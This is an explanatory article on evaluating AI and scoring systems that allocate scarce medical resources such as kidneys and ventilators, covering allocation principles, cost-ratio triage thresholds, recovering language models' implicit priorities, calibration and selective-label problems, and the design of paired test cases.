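# Evaluating AI decisions in allocation dilemmas where no ground truth exists

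## Why some allocation decisions have no single right answer

An allocation dilemma is a choice about who receives a scarce resource, such as a donor kidney or a ventilator, in which reasonable and informed people disagree about the answer. Computers already have a part in such choices. Formulas rank the patients on transplant lists, and hospitals are bringing language models into treatment planning. Developers normally test an AI system by comparing its output with ground truth, meaning an agreed correct answer, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. Allocation dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, which makes these systems hard to assess.

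The shortage behind these choices is large and lasting. About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any one time, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026), and the vast majority need a kidney. Surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants of all kinds in 2025.

### How hospitals set priorities today

When someone in the United States dies and leaves usable organs, a national computer system ranks possible recipients for each organ. Hospitals then accept or decline the organ in that order. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the ranking rules.

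The rules for allocating kidneys use two scores. The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) uses several facts about the donor to estimate how long a kidney will work compared with other kidneys recovered in the past year. Lower scores are better, so a kidney with a KDPI of 20% should outlast 80% of the others. OPTN's *Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) Guide for Clinicians* gives an average of nearly eleven and a half years for kidneys scoring up to 20%, about nine years for scores of 21% to 85%, and a little over five and a half years for higher scores. The Estimated Post-Transplant Survival score (EPTS) describes the patient, and a low score again means a long expected survival. Under the rule in OPTN's *EPTS Guide*, patients who score 20% or less come first only for kidneys with a KDPI of 20% or less. Within each group, patients are ranked by points, which they earn for waiting time, being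 hard to match, being children and some other factors.

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) uses blood tests to estimate how likely a patient is to die within about three months without a transplant, and the patients in most danger generally get the first liver offers. According to OPTN's *Policies*, the latest revision of the score took effect in July 2023. MELD measures only urgency, not how long the patient would live with the new liver.

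Hospitals normally have enough ventilators, so they don't need to rank patients for them. Many US crisis plans have relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each, for a total between 0 and 24. A higher total means more organ failure and a higher risk of death. A high SOFA score typically moves a patient down the ventilator list, even though a high MELD score, which also indicates severe illness, moves a patient up the liver list.

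Emergency departments sort patients by urgency, assuming that staff will eventually reach everyone. After a bombing or an earthquake that assumption fails, and medics may pass over the most badly injured to treat people they have a better chance of saving.

### The competing principles

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* that medicine alone cannot settle who comes first: "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." Biomedical facts determine a patient's prognosis, but someone still has to decide how a good or bad prognosis should affect priority. Persad and colleagues examine eight simple principles, which fall into four families.

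Two of the eight principles aim to treat people equally. A lottery is quick and hard to corrupt, but it gives someone who stands to gain 40 years of life the same chance as someone who stands to gain four months. Persad and colleagues think serving people in order of arrival works poorly as a natural lottery, because well-off and well-connected patients hear about treatments sooner, travel faster and can join several waiting lists.

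Priority for the worst off can also mean two things, because "worst off" can refer to the present or to a whole life. Treating the sickest first helps those in danger now, but a healthier patient with a progressive liver disease may be worse off later, when their liver fails and no organ is left. Treating the youngest first helps those who have had the least life, though applied strictly it would send most resources to infants.

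The third family maximises benefit, counted in lives or life-years, and the two counts can conflict. Persad and colleagues imagine a choice between saving one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years and three 70-year-olds who would each live another 10. Choosing the older group saves more lives but yields 30 life-years, compared with 60 for the 20-year-old.

Allocating by social usefulness can mean giving people priority for what they will do, as with vaccine workers who will save others, or for what they have done, as with past organ donors. This criterion has a bad history. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle rationed dialysis machines partly by "social worth", and critics attacked them for favouring parents and churchgoers.

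Persad and colleagues call a principle *insufficient* if it ignores something that matters and *flawed* if it considers something that doesn't. They think insufficient principles can be combined, but flawed ones should be discarded. They discard order of arrival and sickest first, and build most of the rest into their complete lives system, which gives the best chances to people between roughly 15 and 40. Yet kidney lists, liver lists and emergency rooms rely on waiting time and sickest first. Sickest first was also the most common choice in the first scenario of *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a survey from Jordan, where 48.5% of 754 participants chose it.

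The choice of allocation rule also depends on the resource. In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020), Emanuel, Persad and colleagues put saving the most lives first. They consider length of life after treatment only when patients have similar chances of survival, and use random selection to decide between patients who are still tied. They reject first-come, first-served for ventilators because it would favor people who live near a hospital. They find it more understandable for kidneys, because the shortage is long-standing and patients can survive on dialysis.

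National guidelines still diverged, most visibly over age. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of Covid-19 guidelines, found that the intensive care society of Australia and New Zealand would favour the younger of two patients with similar clinical priority because the younger has lived through fewer stages of life. Canadian and Pakistani guidelines contained similar suggestions. Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry explicitly rejected the criterion, which the Spanish ministry considered a violation of equal human dignity.

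Discussion does not always lead people to agree on one principle, either. Participants in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*, a deliberative study, rejected a lottery as inappropriate when lives are at stake and preferred order of arrival. As they talked, they began to worry that order of arrival would favour people with easier access to hospitals.

### One kidney, two patients

Suppose one kidney becomes available and two patients match it. Patient A is 30 and has waited one year. Patient B is 60 and has waited six years. Assume for illustration that a transplant would add 15 years to A's life and 5 to B's, and that both patients can stay on dialysis for now.

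| Principle | Who gets the kidney | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Most lives | No answer | One kidney helps one person either way |
| Most life-years | A | 15 years gained against 5 |
| Youngest first | A | A has had 30 years of life, B has had 60 |
| Sickest first | Depends | Age and waiting time do not show who is in more danger |
| Waiting time | B | Six years against one |
| Lottery | A or B | Each has a one-in-two chance |
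| Social usefulness | Depends | It would take other facts, such as a past organ donation |

The complete lives system would favour A, who is inside its preferred age band and has the better prognosis. Under the US rule, the order of the same two patients depends on the quality of the kidney. If its KDPI is 20% or less, and A has an EPTS score of 20% or less while B does not (likely, given their ages), A comes first. If the kidney is of middling quality, A loses that advantage, and B's five extra years of waiting will put B ahead unless other points outweigh them.

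Combining the principles does not make the disagreement go away. It moves it into the weights. Let a committee score each patient by the years of life gained, plus *k* points for every year of waiting:

- A scores 15 + *k*
- B scores 5 + 6*k*

The scores are equal when *k* = 2. A gets the kidney if a year of waiting counts for less than two years of life gained, and B gets it if a year of waiting counts for more. Better medical knowledge could correct the estimates of 15 and 5, but it could not determine what *k* should be.

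### Why ground truth is missing

The most obvious obstacle is that informed people disagree about values, and more information about the patients may not resolve the disagreement. This holds even in very simple cases. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) used fourteen choices between two patients from an earlier experiment with human participants. The patients were described only by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and in nine of the fourteen choices they differed in just one of these respects. Even so, 17% of the human responses across all fourteen choices went against the majority. An evaluator could declare the majority right, but that would be a decision about whose view counts, and the minority has made no identifiable mistake.

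Even if everyone agreed to maximise life-years, a second obstacle would remain. A patient's gain from a kidney is the difference between how long they live with it and how long they would have lived without it, and doctors can observe only one of these. If A receives the kidney, doctors will never learn how long A would have lived without it, or how B would have done with the same organ. Researchers can estimate gains across large groups, but the groups are seldom alike. The KDPI guide warns that the real difference between kidneys for any given patient may be smaller than its averages suggest, because the worst-scoring kidneys have tended to go to higher-risk patients and living-donor kidneys to lower-risk ones.

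The many past decisions recorded by hospitals and transplant networks don't establish the right answer, because they show only what people decided, and those people may have been wrong. A system that reproduced every ruling of the Seattle committees would score 100% against their records, but it would also have learned their preference for churchgoers.

A recent case is more troubling because the error was in a routine formula. For years laboratories estimated kidney function with an equation that included a patient's race. It made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which could delay the date from which their waiting time counted. In 2023 OPTN began requiring transplant programmes to correct the waiting times of those affected. A study of 181,314 transplants, reported in HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026), linked the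 change to higher transplant rates among Black patients. An AI system trained on the earlier lists would have learned from the uncorrected waiting times as if they were accurate. Local practice also affects the records. A kidney specialist quoted by ABC News described a roughly 16-fold difference between US centres in how quickly a patient gets a transplant.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) faced the same problem when it planned In the Moment, a research programme on AI for military triage. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) defines a decision as difficult when people trusted to make it disagree, when "no right answer exists", and when doubt about the facts, lack of time and clashing values make it harder still. The full call for proposals, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), adds limited resources to the list.

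The definition combines the claim that trusted people disagree with the claim that no right answer exists, but the two are better kept separate. Researchers can observe disagreement, whereas the second claim is a philosophical thesis that many moral philosophers would deny. An evaluator needs only the first, weaker claim, because an answer that nobody can establish can't be used to grade an AI's decisions.

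DARPA took inspiration from medical imaging, where radiologists may disagree about where an organ's edge is, so developers compare an algorithm's outline with the range of outlines experts draw. The analogy helps up to a point, but an organ has a real edge that experts see imperfectly, whereas the choice between A and B may have no right answer.

### The systems at issue and the ways to test them

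This field involves three kinds of system, which build in value judgements in different places. In a scoring formula, the judgements are in the weights, which people can read and dispute. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) describes a planned composite score that would let the transplant community see how much each attribute counts. Work on the score paused in July 2025, according to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025).

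A predictive model estimates a quantity, such as the chance that a patient survives a year. The judgement lies in choosing what to predict and in how the hospital uses the estimate. A large language model can read a description of A and B and name one of them without anyone writing down a value for *k*, and the training that shaped its answer is hard to inspect.

For any of these systems, an evaluator can start by checking the medical predictions, where evidence can settle much, and ruling out choices that no defensible view supports. Four main tests apply to the remaining choices. A consistency test checks whether the system gives the same answer when nothing relevant has changed, for instance when B's description comes before A's, and whether its answers are compatible with one another. An agreement test compares its choices with those of a reference group, such as transplant doctors, patients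 or the public. A fidelity test measures how closely its choices follow the weights or attributes that its operators gave it or say it uses. A procedural test examines how the decision was made, including whether the rules are public, the reasons are relevant and B can appeal.

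## Separating medical predictions from value judgements

In the kidney example, the 15 and 5 years of life gained were predictions, and *k*, the credit for a year of waiting, was a value judgement. Most allocation decisions contain both, even when the system reports only the chosen patient's name. An evaluator who sees only that the system chose A can't tell whether it overestimated A's prospects or gave little weight to B's wait. The first problem calls for better medical predictions and the second for different instructions, so an evaluator starts by separating the predictions from the value judgements.

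Emergency triage is the easiest case in which to separate medical predictions from value judgements, because the decision is yes or no and there are only two possible errors. The system can keep someone at home who needed hospital care, or send someone to hospital who didn't need it.

### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Let *p* be the estimated probability that a patient needs emergency care. Let *r* be how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral, counting both financial and other harms.

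- Keeping the patient at home does harm only if the patient needed care, so its expected cost is *p* × *r*.
- Referring the patient wastes a visit only if the patient didn't need care, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*.

Referral is the better choice when *pr* > 1 − *p*. Adding *p* to both sides gives *p*(1 + *r*) > 1, and so the rule is to refer when

*p* > 1/(1 + *r*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It falls as missed emergencies count for more.

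| Cost ratio *r* | Threshold | Patient at 5% | Patient at 12% | Patient at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Home | Home | Home |
| 5 | 16.7% | Home | Home | Refer |
| 10 | 9.1% | Home | Refer | Refer |

For the patient with a 12% chance of an emergency, referral has an expected harm of 0.88. Staying at home has an expected harm of 0.12 × 5 = 0.60 when *r* is 5, and 1.20 when *r* is 10. Two doctors could agree on the 12% and still disagree about whether to refer the patient because they use different values of *r*, and no later test result would prove either value wrong. Studies can inform the choice of *r* by showing how often a missed case ends in death, or how much longer everyone waits when referrals rise, but they can't establish how many wasted visits are as bad as one death.

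The formula applies to one patient at a time, which limits its use for rationing. If twenty patients are above the threshold and the hospital has ten beds, the threshold alone doesn't determine which ten to admit. Planners can count an unnecessary admission as worse when beds run short, which lowers *r* and raises the threshold, or rank patients by how much each would gain from a bed. Both methods still need a prediction and a set of weights.

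### Recovering a system's priorities from its choices

A language model asked for triage advice normally gets no cost ratio, but its answers imply one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) developed a way to recover this ratio. They started from a study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In that study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the tool patient descriptions written by clinicians. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies, typically by advising people to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

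That could mean the tool failed to recognise the emergencies, or that it recognised the danger but set the threshold for referral too high. To find out which, Yamin and colleagues reused 576 of the 960 original test cases. As in the original study, they left out 384 cases in which physicians agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether it had to be in an emergency department. Physicians had judged 64 of the remaining cases to be clear emergencies and 512 not to be.

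The researchers put each case to a model in separate queries. One asked for the probability, between 0 and 1, that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning actions or how bad each kind of error would be. Another asked whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. Seven further versions of the yes-or-no question stated in ordinary language how bad a missed emergency was relative to an unnecessary referral, from 1:100 to 100:1. The researchers ran six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three settings for how much the model reasons before it answers.

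They then looked for the threshold *t* that best reproduced a model's yes-or-no answers from its probabilities. Rearranging the threshold formula gives the cost ratio, *r* = (1 − *t*)/*t*. A model that starts answering yes at a probability of about 20% behaves as if a missed emergency were four times as bad as a wasted visit. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals or agreed correct answers, so it also suits cases on which doctors disagree.

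ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies (31 of 64) while sending about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. By default, other models caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Yet all the models ranked the cases well, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health. Yamin and colleagues measured ranking with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. The models scored between 0.95 and 0.99, where random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers concluded that much of the under-triage came from an unstated preference against over-referral.

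Whether ChatGPT Health did badly overall depends on *r*, the number of unnecessary referrals considered as bad as one missed emergency. Suppose a more cautious system catches all 64 emergencies but wrongly refers 28% of the other patients, or about 143 people. ChatGPT Health missed 33 emergencies and wrongly referred about 51 people, which is equivalent to 33*r* + 51 unnecessary referrals. It therefore does better than the cautious system only if *r* is below about 2.8. Few doctors would accept so low a ratio for respiratory failure, but the right value of *r* can't be determined from the test data.

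When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies correctly referred rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold does not explain the whole gap. At the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than a cutoff on GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught, and changing the threshold cannot fix that. They suggest that the tool may not have followed one consistent set of priorities. They could not rerun it because the version originally tested is no longer public and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards.

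The evidence is also narrower than the total of 576 cases suggests. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that the 64 emergencies were variants of just two scenarios, 32 of a worsening asthma attack and 32 of diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The tool missed 28 of the asthma variants and 5 of the ketoacidosis variants, so the 48% largely reflects the asthma scenario. It missed none of 128 further variants describing stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Yamin and colleagues partly address this with a second analysis of 1,248 cases, in which they counted the disputed cases as emergencies. Ranking scores for the models at high reasoning fell to between 0.88 and 0.94, which is still good.

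The missed asthma cases may instead be due to the format of the original test, which made the tool answer with one letter from A to D. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested five other models on an asthma case, 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times with free answers. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to pick a letter and all 25 times when it could answer freely, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. A follow-up on three small open models, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), found that the models' internal activity showed whether a case was an emergency equally well in both formats, but that this signal weakened at the point where the model chose its letter. Neither study tested ChatGPT Health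 itself, but they support checking the assessment and the decision separately, and they suggest that some of what looks like a preference may come from the form of the question.

### Default priorities and stated ones

Yamin and colleagues used all 1,248 cases to estimate each model's default priorities. The estimated ratios favoured safety moderately to strongly, depending on the model and the level of reasoning. A hospital that deploys a model without stating a priority therefore accepts a value judgement it hasn't seen, and that judgement may change when the hospital changes the model or a setting. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, favoured avoiding referrals, so OpenAI's instructions or the format of the original test may have mattered as much as the underlying model.

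How well the models followed a stated ratio varied by family:

- **GPT and DeepSeek** models with reasoning switched on followed the stated ratio closely across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly moved, however extreme the instruction.
- **Claude** Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction at every reasoning level, but not far enough, especially when the stated ratio was as extreme as 0.1 or 100.

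Stating the threshold itself, such as 0.09 in place of a ratio of 10, gave similar results.

Asking a model what ratio it uses is simpler but gives unreliable answers. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on four diagnosis tasks in which the model could also defer. The ratios that models reported for a task in general accounted for 24% to 58% of their decisions, depending on the model. Ratios recovered from the decisions themselves accounted for 61% to 82%.

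### How to check a prediction

Predictions need to be calibrated as well as ranked correctly. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match how often the event happens, so among patients to whom a model assigns a 20% risk of needing emergency care, about 20% should turn out to need it. Evaluators check this by sorting predictions into bands, such as 10% to 20%, and comparing the average prediction in each band with the share of patients in that band who needed emergency care.

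Thresholds work only if the predicted probabilities are well calibrated, and a model can rank patients perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If it halved every probability, the order of the patients and its AUROC would stay the same. But the patient at 12% would now appear at 6%, below the 9.1% threshold for a cost ratio of 10, and would stay at home.

Yamin and colleagues found that most of the triage models were poorly calibrated. They propose moving the decision threshold and leaving the probabilities unchanged. A hospital collects a modest sample of cases that its own clinicians have reviewed, chooses a cost ratio, and finds the threshold that minimizes total cost on that sample. This works as long as the model still ranks patients well and the relationship between its probabilities and real outcomes stays stable.

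Poor calibration also affects how an evaluator should interpret a recovered cost ratio. Suppose a model refers every patient whose predicted risk is above 40%, but the true frequency among patients given a 40% risk is only 20%. The ratio recovered from the model's predictions is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, while the ratio based on actual outcomes is 0.8/0.2 = 4. An evaluator therefore needs the calibration results as well as the recovered ratio to know what trade-off patients face.

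### Outcomes that nobody observes

These checks assume that someone eventually finds out what happened. In rationing, the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can see. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It arises even in ordinary diagnosis. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors learn for certain whether a patient had a disease only if they ordered the definitive test, and that they don't choose patients for testing at random.

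In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, no one could tell whether they would have recovered, because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or another fatal event had intervened first. If developers count all these deaths as failures to recover, a model trained on this data largely learns when doctors tend to give up. Its pessimistic predictions can then encourage doctors to withdraw treatment from similar patients, whose deaths seem to confirm the predictions.

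Leaving patients whose treatment was stopped out of the test could skew the results, because they may differ from the rest. Shen and colleagues instead used estimates from three to five experts per case of the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. Some models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave quite different probabilities for those whose treatment was stopped. Bringing their own model closer to the experts generally made it less accurate on the patients with known outcomes. The expert estimates are informed guesses, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, but a standard test would not have revealed these differences.

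Transplant researchers have larger records and more ways to estimate outcomes they can't observe. One way is to reweight the patients they can observe. *The ETKidney simulator* (2025), built to compare allocation rules for the European organ-sharing body Eurotransplant, estimates how long people would live without a kidney transplant by giving extra weight to untransplanted patients who resemble those who received a kidney. If three in four patients of some type get a transplant, each one still waiting counts as four. The method relies on recorded facts such as age, blood group and disease, so the estimate will be off if surgeons also respond to something unrecorded, such as how frail a patient looks.

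Predictions of a patient's risk with and without treatment can differ in quality. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) used US liver records to estimate the average risk of death within three years at 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The models ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant, scoring 0.749 on a measure similar to AUROC, but scored only 0.561 for risk with a transplant, not far above chance. A rule that puts the sickest patients first needs only the prediction without a transplant, while an estimate of benefit also depends on the less reliable prediction with one.

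Kidneys allow a natural comparison because most deceased donors give two, which go to different people. *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants* (Matsuura, Nemati and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a model could tell which of the two recipients would keep a working kidney for longer. Five models, ranging from linear models to deep learning, were each right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This paired test is closer to the real choice than the usual ranking score, which also compares people who received organs from different donors. The study could use only 11,952 of 55,759 pairs, because for the rest it was not yet known which kidney would last longer. Since everyone in the data received a transplant, the comparison cannot show how the patients would have fared on dialysis.

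Because these predictions are weak, an evaluator considering A and B should check how often estimates like 15 and 5 years have proved right before treating a system's choice as a matter of values.

### Learned rules for ventilators

The Covid-19 pandemic prompted an early attempt to learn rationing rules from data. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) used the records of 807 patients whom a hospital system in the Bronx had put on ventilators between March and May 2020. They wanted rules that staff could read and the public could debate, so they used an algorithm to produce small decision trees. Each tree determines who gets a ventilator and who keeps it after 48 and 120 hours. The main version uses only the SOFA score, whose accuracy differs between racial groups.

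The algorithm minimised a total penalty. The researchers set the penalty at 100 for a patient who died in hospital and 1 for a patient who left alive, and raised both by 10% for each further period on a ventilator. They compared the resulting rule with New York State's 2015 guidelines, which also rely on SOFA, and with first-come, first-served. The hospitals had used up to 253 ventilators for these patients, so the researchers simulated having fewer. With 180 ventilators, the averages were as follows:

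| Rule | Deaths | Deaths above the 543 with no shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Learned tree using SOFA | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| New York State guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| First-come, first-served | 585.3 | 42.3 |

The official guidelines performed only slightly better than allocating ventilators by order of arrival. Of the patients they excluded at the first decision, over 40% would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% of all patients, so at that stage the guidelines did worse than choosing patients at random. The learned rule was simpler and excluded fewer people. It denied a ventilator only to patients with a SOFA score of 11 or more, and withdrew one only at a score of 10 or more.

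Selective labels affect these numbers too. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators or refused anyone, so their records contain no data on what happens to patients who are refused. The researchers had to assume a death rate for these patients, and the figures above use 99%, although the team's clinicians considered 90% or 95% reasonable. The results also come from one hospital system early in the pandemic, and the researchers warn against applying them to other diseases.

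The penalties the model assigns to outcomes contain value judgements that no simulation can test. All survivors count equally, whether they are 25 or 85, and a patient who leaves hospital and dies a month later counts as a success. The researchers also reduced the penalty for a death by a third if the rule had taken the patient off the ventilator, since the machine was then free for someone else. The results held across a wide range of penalties, provided that deaths were penalised far more than survivals, but every setting still measured success by survival to discharge. Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest life-years as an alternative objective for later work.

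### Value judgements inside the prediction

Survival to discharge and survival for five years can both be measured, but someone has to choose which one an allocation system predicts. Suppose patients C and D need the last ventilator. C has an 80% chance of leaving hospital alive but, because of advanced heart disease, only a 30% chance of being alive in five years. D's chances are 65% and 60%. Assume all four predictions are perfect. A system built to predict survival to discharge gives the ventilator to C, and one built to predict five-year survival, the horizon used by the UK liver score, gives it to D. Both systems would pass an accuracy check, which doesn't test the value judgement made in choosing the outcome to predict.

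The kidney study is a less obvious example. Matsuura and colleagues predicted how long a transplanted kidney keeps working, and did not count a patient's death with a working kidney as a failure. Kidneys tend to last longer in older recipients, up to about age 60. A system that gave each kidney to the person in whom it should last longest would therefore tend to choose B, aged 60, over A, aged 30, whereas a system that maximised life-years gained would choose A. The choice of target matters less for hearts. *Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (2026) notes that patients on the heart list usually don't survive long without a transplant, so survival afterwards accounts for most of the life-years gained. Kidney patients can live for years on dialysis, so the difference between the two targets is large.

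In the triage study, three physicians classified each description and then agreed on a label, rather than using observed emergencies. Even "needs emergency care" therefore already reflects their view of how much risk is acceptable at home.

An evaluator can largely separate medical predictions from value judgements by asking who chose the prediction target and why, then rerunning the system's choices with other defensible targets. If patient A ranks first whether the target is one-year survival, five-year survival or life-years, the choice of target doesn't affect who gets priority in that case. If the ranking changes, the disagreement is about values, even if the numbers look objective.

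In language models, beliefs and priorities can also affect each other. In the diagnosis study, Yamin and colleagues added the true probability of disease to the question. If beliefs and priorities were fully separate, this would have corrected the models' beliefs without changing their cost ratios, but the recovered ratios changed too. The models acted as if deferring had become more costly. Random errors in the stated probabilities had little effect on the recovered ratios, so noise is unlikely to be the cause. A cost ratio recovered with one prompt may not hold for another, so evaluators should measure it with the same wording and patient information that the hospital will use.

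## Writing test cases and choosing the form of the answer

A test case is a described situation with a question that both people and the system answer. To study the system's value judgements separately from its predictions, an evaluator can include the prognosis in the case. If the evaluator specifies that a transplant would add 15 years to A's life and 5 to B's, a choice of A can't be attributed to over-optimism about A's health. What the evaluator can learn from the answer then depends on the other facts in the case and on how the respondent is allowed to answer.

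### Building the pairs

The simplest test case presents two patients who differ in one attribute. If A and B would gain equally from the kidney but B has waited longer, the choice shows whether waiting counts and in which direction. To learn how much it counts, the evaluator needs pairs in which two attributes conflict. Suppose A would gain 15 years from the kidney and has waited one year, while B would gain 5 years. The evaluator then lengthens B's wait a year at a time. Under the earlier formula, which adds *k* points per year of waiting to the years gained, B scores higher when *k* is greater than 10/(*w* − 1), where *w* is B's wait in years. A system that picks A when B has waited five years, and switches to B at six, behaves as if *k* were between 2 and 2.5.

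In some pairs, one patient should dominate the other, meaning that their claim is at least as strong on every relevant consideration and stronger on at least one. These pairs serve as controls. A respondent who picks the patient with the weaker claim may have misread the case or stopped paying attention, and the evaluator should know this before interpreting that respondent's answers to harder pairs.

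Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, built a complete set of pairs. They first asked 100 people which attributes should and shouldn't affect priority for a kidney. Respondents named age 80 times as something that should count, health-related behaviour 53 times, general health 44 times and dependents 18 times. The instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count. The researchers then gave each of the top three attributes two levels: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.

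Three two-level attributes give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 patient profiles, and 8 profiles give (8 × 7)/2 = 28 pairs. If being young, drinking little and having had no cancer all count as advantages, the pairs divide as follows:

| Attributes that differ | Pairs | Dominance | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Two | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Three | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 19 | 9 |

Only nine pairs contain a trade-off, and some of the 19 dominance pairs make poor controls. Spain's health ministry rejected age as a criterion, so a respondent who doesn't count being 30 as an advantage hasn't made a mistake. The ten dominance pairs that hold age constant are safer controls.

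An attribute that almost everyone considers irrelevant makes another useful control. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, included handedness as an attribute in a triage task. The text around a pair needs as much care as the pair itself. In the same study, adding a short cue in favour of one group moved models' choices by 15 percentage points on average, while rerunning the same questions moved them by 1.1 points.

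Complete sets of pairs soon become too large, so evaluators have to select from them. Going from two to three levels per attribute raises the number of profiles from 8 to 27 and the number of pairs from 28 to 351. However, a set with only two levels per attribute can't show whether a respondent stops caring about an attribute beyond some point. Dickerson and colleagues used fourteen pairs from *Indecision Modeling* (2020), although the four ages, three drinking levels and three numbers of dependents they describe would allow 630.

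### How people reason about the pairs

Many people do stop caring beyond some point. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty members of the US public online. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee writing new rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about a patient should count, thought aloud while choosing between the patients in each of three pairs, and then discussed whether AI could help.

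The interviewers built the first pair separately for each participant, using two attributes the participant had called relevant and setting them against each other. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and described patients by years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious past crimes. Both came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a study that repeated kidney choices across sessions. Many of that study's participants had changed their answers to these two pairs. Keswani's participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

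People who agreed that an attribute mattered often disagreed about why. Waiting time could mean urgency, years of suffering on dialysis, or a fair place in the queue. Some who thought of it as time on dialysis counted it only once it reached five to ten years. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, so the background text helped shape the answers.

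Half the participants used cutoffs like this or treated an attribute unevenly in some other way. One cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, because they thought the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. The same participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time as too small and decided by years of life gained. Several others also ignored attributes on which the patients barely differed, and some then based their decision on a single attribute, though not always the same one. In the third pair, one participant chose the patient who would gain 20 years over the one who would gain 10, while another chose the patient who had waited longer. Others gave each patient points for every advantage and compared the totals.

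Four participants changed their minds about whether an attribute was relevant, sometimes because explaining their view brought up reasons against it. One had dismissed working hours, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Six lacked confidence in their judgements, and some said more information could change those judgements. When the interviewers described five decision strategies, many participants said weighting the attributes best matched their own thinking, but they could say only which attributes weighed more, not by how much. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in this field, and 17 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight.

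Researchers often model such judgements with a linear formula, which gives a fixed number of points per unit of each attribute and adds them up. The formula with *k* is an example. Keswani and colleagues point out several things it misses:

- **Cutoffs.** If one dependent earns three points, two earn six. The formula then separates two parents whom the participant above would treat alike.
- **Interactions.** Two participants counted dependents only if the children or the patient were young, so the weight of one attribute depended on another.
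- **Context.** One participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were close on other attributes.
- **Changes of mind.** A formula fitted once to someone's answers leaves no room for views that develop during a discussion.

Decision trees can represent cutoffs and interactions, but they would need different rules for each person, and possibly a great many of them.

The study fitted no models, so it doesn't show how badly a linear formula would predict these people's choices. Its twenty participants were mostly women and leaned liberal. Dickerson and colleagues report results from an earlier dataset in which 132 people each judged 40 pairs. A decision tree trained on the first 30 answers from each person predicted about 78% of the rest, and a neural network did no better. Both methods can represent cutoffs, so much of the remaining error probably comes from differences between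 people and from individuals' inconsistency.

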